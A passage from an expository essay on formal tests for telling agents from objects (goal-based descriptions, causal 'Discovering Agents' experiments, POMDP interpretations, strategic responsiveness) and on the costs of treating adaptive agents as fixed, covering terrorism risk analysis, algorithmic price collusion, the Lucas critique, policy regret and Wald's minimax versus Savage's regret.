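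One way to avoid handpicking the devices is to include every rule that a computer could follow and give each a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. Some of these rules contain a planning program and a goal. If the planner takes k bits, the probability that the device mixture assigns to the observed behavior can be lower than that of a goal-based description by a factor of at most about 2^k. Describing things by their goals therefore has only a limited advantage for an observer with unlimited computing power.

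Orseau and colleagues also considered weights that penalise slow rules. This penalty doesn't apply to the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested penalising long goals more heavily. They accept that the answer depends on the observer and call it a subjective probability.

The comparison needs some preference for simple goals to work. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) studied systems known only by how their outputs depend on their inputs. They paired each system with an environment that includes a condition for success, and proved that a policy is deterministic if and only if some such environment makes it the uniquely best policy. So if the stone's fall follows a deterministic rule, some goal makes falling in exactly that way the only best policy, even if the goal amounts to "move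 like this". A policy that randomises is never uniquely best when every alternative is allowed, much as no belief made an even mixture the only rational choice in matching pennies, but it can be uniquely best among policies that lack memory. McGregor and colleagues question whether this kind of comparison can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

Researchers also disagree about what a good score would prove. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a critic who grants that talk of goals is a useful shortcut but insists that an AI system is really just a mechanism. The paper replies that, on Dennett's criterion, the shortcut's usefulness is at least good evidence that the system is an agent. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting data with the intentional stance is different from explaining what causes the behaviour.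 The difference matters in practice when conditions change. "It wants to win" predicts the Go program's moves well under the usual rules. If the organisers announced that the player with less territory would win, this description would predict very different moves, but the program would keep playing as before.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock stuck in a pipe may reduce the flow of water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

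The calculation by Orseau and colleagues faces two objections. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description of it is so short that adding a goal can't make it shorter, which is why the rock with two moves produced a tie. Second, the calculation considers only what the system actually does, so it may mistake something that is optimal by accident for an agent. Better lists of rules and goals can help with the rock, but they can't replace observing what happens when the pipe changes.

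The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

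and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. When the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, these two numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It also goes left if q stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If both change, it goes right again.

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes with mechanism variables. The mouse's choice, its position and its reward are ordinary variables, and each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is p, the mechanism for the reward is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones, it can adapt to a change in a mechanism, because the change lasts through all the rounds. It can't prepare for a change to an ordinary variable, such as a single push to the left,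 because that happens in one round after the mouse has finished learning.

Their discovery algorithm begins by testing pairs of variables. The experimenter changes one variable while holding all the variables outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second responds. In the mouse example, this produces arrows from both the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

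The experimenter must then work out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. For each mechanism, she cuts the effects of the variable it governs and tests whether the mouse's decision rule still responds to the mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about the ice only as a means to the cheese. The reward has no further effects to cut, so the response to the cheese remains. She also checks that this response disappears when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, because an agent adapts for the sake of the effects of its choice.

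An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. If a terminal arrow runs from one variable's mechanism to another's, the first variable is a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, and the second is a decision. Both belong to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other, as when X simply causes Y and Y causes Z, the algorithm finds no agents.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the right agents under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way, and only decisions may have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Finally, each agent's decisions must connect to its own utilities in a way that distinguishes it from other agents. For example, when a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithm merges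 them into a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) studies groups that act as one agent, and says that philosophical accounts generally lack the formal tools to identify them rigorously. It also describes 2024 work by MacDermott and colleagues on measuring how goal-directed a system is.

For the five cases, the experiment gives clearer answers than the comparison of goals and rules. The stone falls the same way whatever its landing would cause, and the rock behaves the same whatever the width of the pipe. The shopkeeper adapts if he finds out about the change. If he doesn't adapt, he may not have heard about it, so a negative result is weak evidence about a person until the experimenter has made sure that he knows.

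Suppose an electrician replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooling unit. The thermostat still turns the unit on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this definition the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent. Similarly, the Go program's frozen policy would not change under new rules, but the training process would have produced a different policy, so training is part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

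The answer therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary and which variables she includes. If she leaves out the thing an agent values, the algorithm labels the causes of that thing as the agent's utilities. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this problem is general, because calling something an agent requires an observer to choose its boundary, the variables that make it the source of its actions, and standards for what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. It also argues that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another rules it out. So two careful observers could disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent without either having made a mistake in the experiment.

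### Looking inside the machine

An observer who knows how a system works inside can use a different test. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) describes how to check whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, a decision-maker tries to collect as much reward as possible over time but cannot see the true state of the world, only signals about it. For each internal state of the machine, the observer assigns probabilities to the possible hidden states of a POMDP. The interpretation is consistent if every signal moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief is what Bayes' rule requires, and if the machine's output in each state is the best action for that belief.

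One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which an observer reads as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. At 0, which the observer reads as certainty that the hidden state is 2, the machine takes action 1. The hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. The machine next receives one kind of signal with probability 1/5 if the new state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 after that signal is (1/5) / (1/5 + 3/5) = 1/4. The machine's update rule also changes its internal state from 0 to exactly 1/4.

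This machine passes even though it follows a fixed rule, as the frozen Go policy does. It also passes in any environment, because its beliefs and actions only have to be consistent with each other, and its model of the world may be wrong. A thermostat passes if the observer treats its two states as the beliefs "cold" and "warm" and assumes a reward for heating a cold room. It still passes after the electrician installs the cooling unit, whereas Kenton and colleagues would take its failure to adapt as evidence that it is not an agent.

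The rock in the pipe also passes, trivially, because the observer can give it one internal state, one unchanging belief and a reward for staying put. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine and its interpretation together an agent, so passing means only that such an interpretation exists. Their conditions also require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes approximate reasoners, probably including the shopkeeper. The test works better for finding out what a known machine could be said to believe than for sorting unfamiliar things into agents and objects.

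### Changing what other people stand to gain

Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent doesn't require other agents to be present. The mouse qualifies though it faces only ice and cheese, and Crusoe would qualify alone on his island. A strategic agent also takes account of what others are likely to do. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) looked for a precise criterion for this. They needed one for models of human play that start from a player who does not reason about others at all. Earlier work had declared certain rules nonstrategic, but a rule written without reference to other people's beliefs might be equivalent to one that refers to them.

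They define a behavioural model as a function that takes any game and gives the probabilities of one player's actions. The model is other-responsive if that player behaves differently in at least two games where her own payoffs are identical. In the version of matching pennies with a fine for hiding heads, the fine changed only the hider's payoffs, but the guesser who knew that the hider was rational still switched to tails, so she is other-responsive. The shopkeeper is other-responsive if he raises his prices when he hears that a rival's costs have gone up, even though his own profit at each combination of his price and the rival's hasn't changed.

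Wright and Leyton-Brown also require that the player care somewhat about its own payoffs. An action is strictly dominant if it gives the player a higher payoff than any other action, whatever the other players do. A model is dominance-responsive if the player's behaviour differs in some way between any two games where the same action is strictly dominant in one and strictly worse than some alternative in the other. They call a model strategic if it is both other-responsive and dominance-responsive. These conditions are weak enough that a player can satisfy them and still make many mistakes.

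An elementary model gives each possible outcome of a game a single score and chooses using only those scores. A player who follows maximin, picks the action with the best possible result, or minimizes her greatest possible regret scores each outcome by her own payoff. A player who wants the largest total for everyone scores outcomes by the sum of the payoffs, and one who cares about fairness scores them by the gap between the best-off and worst-off players.

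The definition has to exclude scores that encode both players' payoffs in one number. For example, payoffs of 3 and 7 could be written as 3.7, which would let a player recover both. Wright and Leyton-Brown require that the score either depends on only one player's payoff or loses information about each player's payoff, meaning that for every player, some payoff combinations that differ for that player receive the same score.

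Their separation theorem states that a dominance-responsive model is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. A player who scores outcomes by total payoff shows why a single score is not enough. In one game, Up gives her 3 and the other player 1, while Down gives her 1 and the other player 3, whatever the other player does. A second game swaps the results of Up and Down. Up is strictly dominant in the first game and Down in the second, but every outcome in both games scores 4, so she must behave identically in both. She is not dominance-responsive, and therefore not strategic. If she scored outcomes by her own payoff, she could distinguish these games, but she could never respond to a change that affected only the other player.

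Conversely, a dominance-responsive model that is not strategic cannot be other-responsive, so its behaviour depends only on the player's own payoffs. Those payoffs can serve as the single score, which makes the model elementary.

A combination of elementary models can fail to be elementary. One example is a model of a player who sometimes pursues her best possible result and sometimes the largest total. Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that such a combination is still nonstrategic if the component models' scores, taken together, also lose information in the required way.

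In a zero-sum game, one player's payoffs determine the other's, so a player can find her equilibrium policy from her own payoffs alone. The guesser who randomises evenly might have reasoned about the hider, or she might apply maximin to every game. To tell which, an observer would have to change only the hider's payoffs, and the game would then no longer be zero-sum. A single change in behaviour shows that a player is other-responsive, but no number of games without a change can show that she isn't, because another game might still produce one.

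The five cases now look like this:

| Case | Do goals explain it better than a rule? | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? | Does it respond when only others' payoffs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No |
| Rock that fits a pipe | Tie, or yes by accident | No | No |
| Thermostat | Close to a tie | Only together with its maker | No |
| Frozen Go policy | Yes | Only together with its training | No |
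| Shopkeeper | Yes, if he rarely changes goals | Yes, if he knows of the change | Only if he considers others' incentives |

The Go policy fails in the last column because it has no information about its opponent's payoffs. The policy would choose the same moves even if its opponent had been bribed to lose. A program that read every player's payoffs and computed an equilibrium would be strategic in Wright and Leyton-Brown's sense, even if its code never changed. A shopkeeper who always sets his prices 20% above cost would not be strategic in that sense, although he is a person with goals.

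### Agents that do not respond, and objects that do

A thing can pass all three tests and still not respond to the decision-maker. Suppose the shopkeeper watches his rivals closely but printed his price list in January, and the decision-maker chooses in June whether to buy. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before agents have set their policies, which the agents can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which they can't adapt to even if their policies are no longer rational. If she had announced her plans in December, he might have taken them into account, but by June his prices are fixed for her.

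In a diagram like the mouse's, she needs to know whether there is an arrow from her own decision rule to the shopkeeper's. An agent may respond to some things around it and not to others. *Discovering Agents* describes a learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward from each action and an actor that chooses actions using those estimates. If the actions start to have different effects on the world, the critic revises its estimates and the actor responds to them. But if the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, changes in the world don't affect the actor. Both parts count as agents, but only the critic responds directly to changes in the world.

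The counting machine from matching pennies has the opposite combination. It hides whichever side the guesser has called less often, ignores everyone's payoffs, and would behave the same way if the rules changed to reward it for being found out. It is neither an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition nor strategic by Wright and Leyton-Brown's. But when the guesser changes her policy, the machine's behaviour changes too. An experimenter would draw an arrow from the guesser's policy to the machine's behaviour, then find that the arrow is not terminal, because the machine would keep counting even if its choices had no effect on anything. The algorithm generally drops arrows like this when it converts its diagram into a list of agents and their decisions, although the guesser loses 1 a round by ignoring this one.

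Wright and Leyton-Brown note that many no-regret learning rules, which in the long run do about as well as the best single action would have done, need only the learner's own payoffs. A rival who follows one of these rules is nonstrategic in their sense, but he will still gradually adapt to his opponent's habits.

The algorithm can also miss an agent whose only reason to act well is that others respond to its policy. For example, a supplier might be able to choose high or low quality at no cost to himself, while the buyer can't judge the quality until after she has ordered. Within a single round, his choice affects only her payoff, and her order affects his. He has a reason to keep the quality high because she will stop ordering if she learns that his policy is to send poor goods. Kenton and colleagues show that their algorithm labels a choice like his as chance, since their assumptions rule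 out agents who influence their own results in this way. A buyer who relied on that label would treat the quality of the goods as something she can't influence, even though her ordering policy gives the supplier a reason to maintain it.

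## What goes wrong when a responsive agent is treated as fixed

A buyer who treats her supplier's quality as a matter of chance may do well for years. Suppose good parts cost the supplier slightly more to make than bad ones, and the buyer inspects every delivery and finds 2% of the parts faulty. She decides that so few faults do not justify the cost of inspecting, and stops. The supplier notices and switches to the cheaper parts, and the fault rate rises. The 2% figure was accurate, but it depended on the supplier expecting her to inspect.

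In many of these failures, someone measures a regularity in another agent's behaviour and builds a plan on it, then the other agent sees the plan or feels its effects, and the regularity disappears. More deliveries in the buyer's records would not have warned her, because she inspected every one of them and so could not see what uninspected deliveries would be like.

### Attack probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment grew out of the study of accidents in nuclear reactors. Analysts estimate how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, and the results help to decide where to spend money on safety. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the method for terrorism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended this use. They multiplied three numbers:

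risk = probability of attack × probability that an attack succeeds × consequences of success.

Every probability depends on what the analyst knows, they argued, and they saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and earthquakes.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard, so he carries out the third. If the experts move that attack to the top, he will choose whichever attack has taken its place, so no ranking he can read will put the real attack first.

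Another attacker, unsure what would work, might copy the top of the list. Then even a ranking that the experts drew at random would be right about its first item. Either attacker could read the same list, so its accuracy depends on how the attacker uses it, and the formula has no term for that.

Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because the attacker may know things that the experts don't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a defender spends her whole budget on a port where an attack has a 60% chance of success, and nothing on a port where the chance is 30%. But the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on the first port would succeed, and he attacks the second if it wouldn't. Splitting the budget would save 576,000 lives on average, while her plan would save 540,000.

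Past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invented this record of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the overall success rates in the bottom row will think that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed as type B, and will strengthen her defences against type A. But elite and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with type B. Type B's overall rate is low only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the type B attacks. If the new defences push everyone to type B and each group keeps its success rate with type B, the share of all attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%.

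The example is somewhat strained, because the elite attackers chose type A a thousand times although type B worked far more often for them. Something else must have put them off type B, perhaps its cost. But a real success rate could mislead in the same way, since it depends both on how difficult the attack is and on whom the attackers decide to send, and new defences can change that decision.

According to Brown and Cox's *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim.

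The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast conflicts. Ezell cited a US military warning system whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could come close to both figures by relying largely on what had happened in earlier periods. Such a model can score well because most countries behave as they did before, but it misses every outbreak of conflict and every end to one.

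Ezell's claim about probability still holds if the defender gives up the single number for "probability of attack". She can assign probabilities to an attacker's choices, as Kadane and Larkey would allow, provided she does so separately for each defence she might build and accounts for what he might learn. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information in this way. They object to skipping that modelling and using a probability based only on what the defender knows now. Their examples prove that this can misdirect money, but not how often it does.

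### Two sellers who ignore each other

The attacker has a reason to upset the defender's plan, but two shops that estimate their customers' demand can upset each other's estimates by accident, without either knowing that the other exists. Hansen and colleagues trace the study of sellers who wrongly behave as monopolists to a 1975 paper by Alan Kirman.

A small example, with figures from Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, illustrates how this can go. Two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply, and each shop's sales are

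0.48 − 0.9 × (its own price) + 0.6 × (its rival's price).

If both shops knew this and played a best response, each would charge 0.40, sell 0.36 and earn 0.144. If they colluded to maximize their joint earnings, each would charge 0.80, sell 0.24 and earn 0.192.

Each shop fits a straight line, a − b × price, to its own past prices and sales, without knowing the formula or looking at its rival's price. It then charges the price that would earn the most on that line, a/(2b).

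Suppose the two shops' past prices varied independently. The rival's price then only adds noise around an average to a shop's sales, so the shop estimates b correctly as 0.9. If the rival has charged 0.60 on average, the shop estimates a as 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84 and charges 0.84/1.8, or about 0.47. The rival does the same. If both keep fitting new lines to recent sales, with small independent variations in price, their prices fall to about 0.42, then 0.41, and settle at the equilibrium of 0.40, although neither shop has modelled the other.

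Now suppose that the two prices have always moved together, perhaps because both shops followed the same wholesaler's price list. Whenever a shop raised its price by 0.10, its rival did too, so the shop lost only 0.03 in sales instead of the 0.09 it would have lost by acting alone. Its fitted line is 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and the best price on that line is 0.80. Both shops arrive at the collusive price without any agreement. Either could earn 0.256 by cutting its price to about 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.80, but they don't discover this because they have never seen one price move alone.

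Most histories lie between these two. If a rival's price has tended to move by r times any change in the shop's own price, and prices settle, they settle at 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6r), which is 0.40 when r is 0 and 0.80 when r is 1. When the two prices have tended to move in opposite directions, r is negative and the settled price is below the competitive price.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, describe some researchers' conjecture that a monopolist's demand model may pick up the effects of competition by itself. They examine two sellers who ignore each other and refit their demand lines after every sale period. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary, prices converge to the competitive level if each seller knows the true slope and estimates only the intercept. If each knows the true intercept and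 estimates only the slope, prices converge to the collusive level, because the rival's influence then has to go into the slope. If both numbers are unknown, prices can end above or below the competitive level, depending on where they start.

Hansen, Misra and Pai simulated sellers that experiment with prices as they learn. Each seller chose among 91 prices and scored each one by adding its average profit so far to a bonus that was larger for prices the seller had rarely tried. It always charged the price with the highest score. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when random variation in profits was largest, which was statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price of 0.40. When the variation was smallest, the median was 0.75.

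This happened because, with little noise, the two shops ran the same calculation on nearly the same results, so they tended to try the same prices at the same time. Hansen and colleagues proved that with two possible prices and no noise, the shops charge identical prices from the third round on, and that the share of rounds at the low price shrinks towards zero. When they instead gave both shops an algorithm that picked a price at random 1% of the time and otherwise picked the most profitable price so far, the median was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

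They also looked at the two leading sellers of each of 830 products on Amazon. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and 1, and products with steadier demand tended to have higher correlations and relatively higher prices. Both patterns fit the simulations, but Hansen and colleagues did not claim that their mechanism produced the patterns, since they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs.

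Two shops at 0.80 have each committed a miss, and both earn more than they would in equilibrium. Their customers bear the cost.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem for government policy. Economists used statistical relationships from past data to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that these depended partly on what people had expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationships.

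The standard illustration is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point inflation rises above them, because higher prices make wages agreed earlier cheaper for employers in real terms. For years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, and people have expected 2%. In the records, 4% inflation therefore goes with 4% unemployment. A government that takes this for a fixed trade-off might aim for 6% inflation every year, hoping for 3% unemployment. But once workers expect 6% inflation, they bargain for wages to match, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

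Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, then work out how they would behave under each policy. The old figures can still be useful for some purposes. For example, a single month of surprise inflation might lower unemployment by about as much as the records indicate, because workers can't prepare for it.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

A learner can mistake a responsive agent for a fixed one even when she looks back over her results. Researchers who study learning over many rounds usually measure a player's success by her regret, which compares her total loss with what she would have lost by repeating the best single action. That comparison is difficult because it depends on what the other player would have done if she had repeated that action.

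Take a prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds. Each player loses 0.2 in a round where both cooperate and 0.6 where both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 1. One player's partner cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever she did in the round before.

A player who always defects loses nothing in the first round and 0.6 in each of the other 99, for a total of 59.4. Ordinary regret treats her partner's moves as fixed. Her partner defected 99 times, so she would have lost 99.2 by always cooperating against those same moves, and she has no regret. But if she had cooperated from the start, her partner would have cooperated too, and she would have lost only 20.

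Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to correct this. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be the player's acts, and let fₜ be her loss in round t, which may depend on everything she has done so far. If y is the single act she might have repeated, the two measures are

regret = max over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

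where E is the average over any randomness in her choices. Ordinary regret changes her act in one round at a time and leaves her earlier acts in place. Arora and colleagues point out that this describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the acts she played while she secretly plays others. Policy regret changes the whole history, so the opponent's reactions change with it. For the defector it is 59.4 − 20 = 39.4. When losses depend only on the current act, as they do with falling rocks, the two measures agree.

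The two kinds of regret can also favour opposite behaviour. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. In this game, a player who always cooperates has a policy regret of zero but an ordinary regret of 20, because she could have gained by defecting in every round if her partner had never reacted. The two shops near the collusive price have the same kind of ordinary regret. In the simulations with the least noise, each earned 81% of what it could have earned if its rival's prices had stayed fixed, but a rival that learns from its own sales might have changed them.

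Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Their proof uses a simple opponent. Any algorithm the player uses has some act that it plays first with a probability p above zero. The opponent sets her loss to 0 in the first round. If she opened with that act, he sets her loss to 1 in every later round, and otherwise he keeps it at 0. Over T rounds her average total loss is p(T − 1), while repeating any other act would have given her a total loss of 0. Her policy regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds. With p = ½ and 1,000 rounds it is 499.5. Her ordinary regret is zero, because nothing she does after the first round changes her losses. She can't learn to avoid the trap, because she has no warning before her first move and can't undo it afterwards.

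The proof holds only if the opponent never forgets. If his reactions depend only on her last few acts, she can repeat each act for a block of rounds longer than his memory and judge it by its average loss over the block. Against the partner who copies her last move, a block of ten rounds of cooperation after a block of defection averages (1 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.28. Ten rounds of defection after a block of cooperation average (9 × 0.6)/10 = 0.54. Cooperating therefore has the lower average loss over a block, even though defecting has the lower loss in any single round. Arora and colleagues proved that with this method policy regret per round shrinks towards zero, though somewhat more slowly than ordinary regret.

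### When the mistake costs little

Treating a responsive agent as fixed does no harm if the agent would have made the same choice anyway. Suppose the attacker's research in the two-port example could move the 60% chance only to 40% or 80%, and the 30% chance only to 25% or 35%. He would attack the first port whatever he found. Brown and Cox say that the conventional advice to defend only that port would then be correct.

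It is harder to say when learners can safely ignore one another, since each keeps changing. In independent learning, each learner treats the others as part of its environment. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, studied such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners knew neither the structure of the game nor what their competitors did. According to Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Douglas and colleagues extended the result about shops that move in step to all deterministic algorithms of this type, provided that both players use the same algorithm and there is no noise. Baek and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof that another group of learning algorithms, including some that choose at random, reaches the equilibrium in repeated price competition.

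Baek and colleagues found that independent experiments at the start are not enough to keep prices competitive. Their firms independently try random prices for a while, then charge whatever price their fitted lines imply is best. If the opening prices were similar and on the same side of the competitive price, the fitted lines lead all the firms to move their prices in the same direction. Their prices become correlated despite the independent experiments, and remain so. When all firms open around the same average price and vary it very little, their prices end at the monopoly level if that average was below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, and stay near the average if it was between the two. Simulations of the Boston-area rental market, with more realistic demand, also produced prices above the competitive level.

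In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), the sellers never stop experimenting with prices. If all of them ignore their rivals and their experiments get smaller over time, prices may end anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive level, and the result varies from run to run. If the experiments stay large enough, prices converge to the competitive level, but the sellers give up some profit indefinitely because a random price is usually not the most profitable one.

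Sellers who include their rivals' prices in their estimates avoid that lasting cost. If only one of two sellers does this, that seller earns the full competitive revenue in the long run and the other earns less. Wu and Zeevi conclude that modelling rivals is the better choice whatever the other sellers do, and that ignoring them does not reliably produce collusion.

These two results are compatible because the experiments continue in only one of them. Baek and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 in which sellers who kept experimenting independently reached the competitive price, unless something else, such as imitation, linked them. In a 2025 study of two firms that both ignore competition, Lin and Sarıtaç likewise found conditions under which prices become competitive, but also found that prices can rise above that level when the firms' experiments are correlated or when one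 firm's algorithm responds faster than the other's.

Even a seller who keeps experimenting learns mainly about the immediate effect of a price if she changes it every period. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that some pricing algorithms that observe their rivals' past prices learn to punish price cuts in later periods. A seller who tested one-day cuts against such a rival would record the extra sales and might attribute the following week's losses to chance. To measure the punishment, she would have to keep each price long enough for her rival to respond.

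## What worst-case planning gives up when nothing is hostile

A seller who never tries a lower price because she fears rivals will punish her gives up sales for nothing if the shop across the road isn't watching her. Anyone who follows maximin in every decision constantly risks this kind of false alarm, because the rule requires planning for the worst outcome whether or not anyone is trying to bring it about.

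### How nature became an opponent

Abraham Wald, who worked on quality control of military supplies during the Second World War, brought maximin into statistics. One example in his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing what proportion is defective. She can test some units first, but tests cost money. Her risk is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of testing, and it depends on both her procedure and the true proportion of defective units.

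If the inspector had probabilities for that proportion, she could pick the procedure with the lowest average risk. Wald thought such probabilities might not exist, or she might not know them. In that case, he considered it reasonable to pick the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. Statisticians call this rule minimax, and it is equivalent to maximin with losses written as negative gains.

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) reports that Wald had already proposed the rule in 1939, and that in 1945 he presented the inspector's problem as a zero-sum game. The inspector chooses a procedure, Nature chooses the proportion of defects, and neither knows the other's choice. Wald saw that the comparison fails in one respect, because Nature can hardly be said to want the inspector's risk to be high. But he wrote that because the inspector doesn't know Nature's choice, it is "perhaps not unreasonable"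 for her to behave as if Nature wanted this.

Not knowing what Nature has chosen is a weak reason for the inspector to plan for the worst case, because it doesn't mean Nature will respond to what she chooses. In matching pennies, random guessing protected the guesser because the hider could study her habits and use them against her. Wald explained that minimax policies are stable in a zero-sum game because neither player can gain by discovering the other's policy. The inspector, however, can gain a great deal by discovering the proportion of defects, which is why she runs tests.

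Wald also showed that, under general conditions, a minimax procedure is the one a Bayesian would choose if she started from the least favourable probabilities, which are those that make the average risk of her best procedure as high as possible. Someone who uses minimax to avoid assigning probabilities therefore acts as if she had assigned very pessimistic ones.

### Savage's objection

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of his 1954 book, called this use of the rule ultrapessimistic. He discussed an example by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann in which a forecaster watches many tosses of a coin and then states a probability g that the next toss will be heads. She pays a fine of (1 − g)² if it lands heads and g² if it lands tails. If the coin's true probability of heads is p, her expected fine is

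(g − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecast of ½ gives an expected fine of ¼, whatever p is. Any other forecast gives a higher expected fine if the coin is fair. The minimax forecast is therefore ½, even after she has seen 990 heads in 1,000 tosses. If p is 0.99, she will pay 0.25 on average, whereas a forecast of 0.99 would cost her about 0.01.

The trouble comes from the second term in the formula, p(1 − p), which is the fine she would expect to pay even if she knew p. This term is largest for a fair coin, so the rule concentrates on the case where she can do least to help herself. Savage's remedy was to subtract the unavoidable part. The regret of an act, in a given state of the world, is the most she could have earned in that state minus what the act earns. Savage preferred to call this "loss" because he found "regret" emotionally charged, but economists usually say regret. Minimax regret picks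 the act whose greatest regret is smallest.

The forecaster's regret is (g − p)². To minimize its maximum, she has to use the record, and her best forecast is the share of heads she has seen, moved slightly towards ½.

The same change helps the guesser in matching pennies when a coin of unknown bias replaces the hider and she has seen it land once. If she calls the side she saw, she averages (2p − 1)², where p is the coin's chance of heads. This is 0 for a fair coin and positive for any other. If she guesses at random, she averages 0 whatever the bias. Both policies have a worst case of 0, so maximin gives her no reason to use what she saw. Had she known the bias, she could have averaged |2p − 1|. Guessing at random can fall a full point short of that, while calling the side she saw never falls more than ¼ point short.

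### Problems with regret

Savage didn't think minimax regret was right either. With 10,000 tosses, the minimax-regret forecast has a smaller expected squared error than the plain share of heads only if the probability of heads is between about 0.43 and 0.57. Even in that range, the plain share's error is at most about 2% larger. If the probability is 0.9, the plain share's error is just over a third of the other forecast's. Most people would choose the plain share, because they don't believe the coin is almost certainly close to fair. Savage concluded that they were relying on personal probabilities, and that minimax was "at best a rule of thumb".

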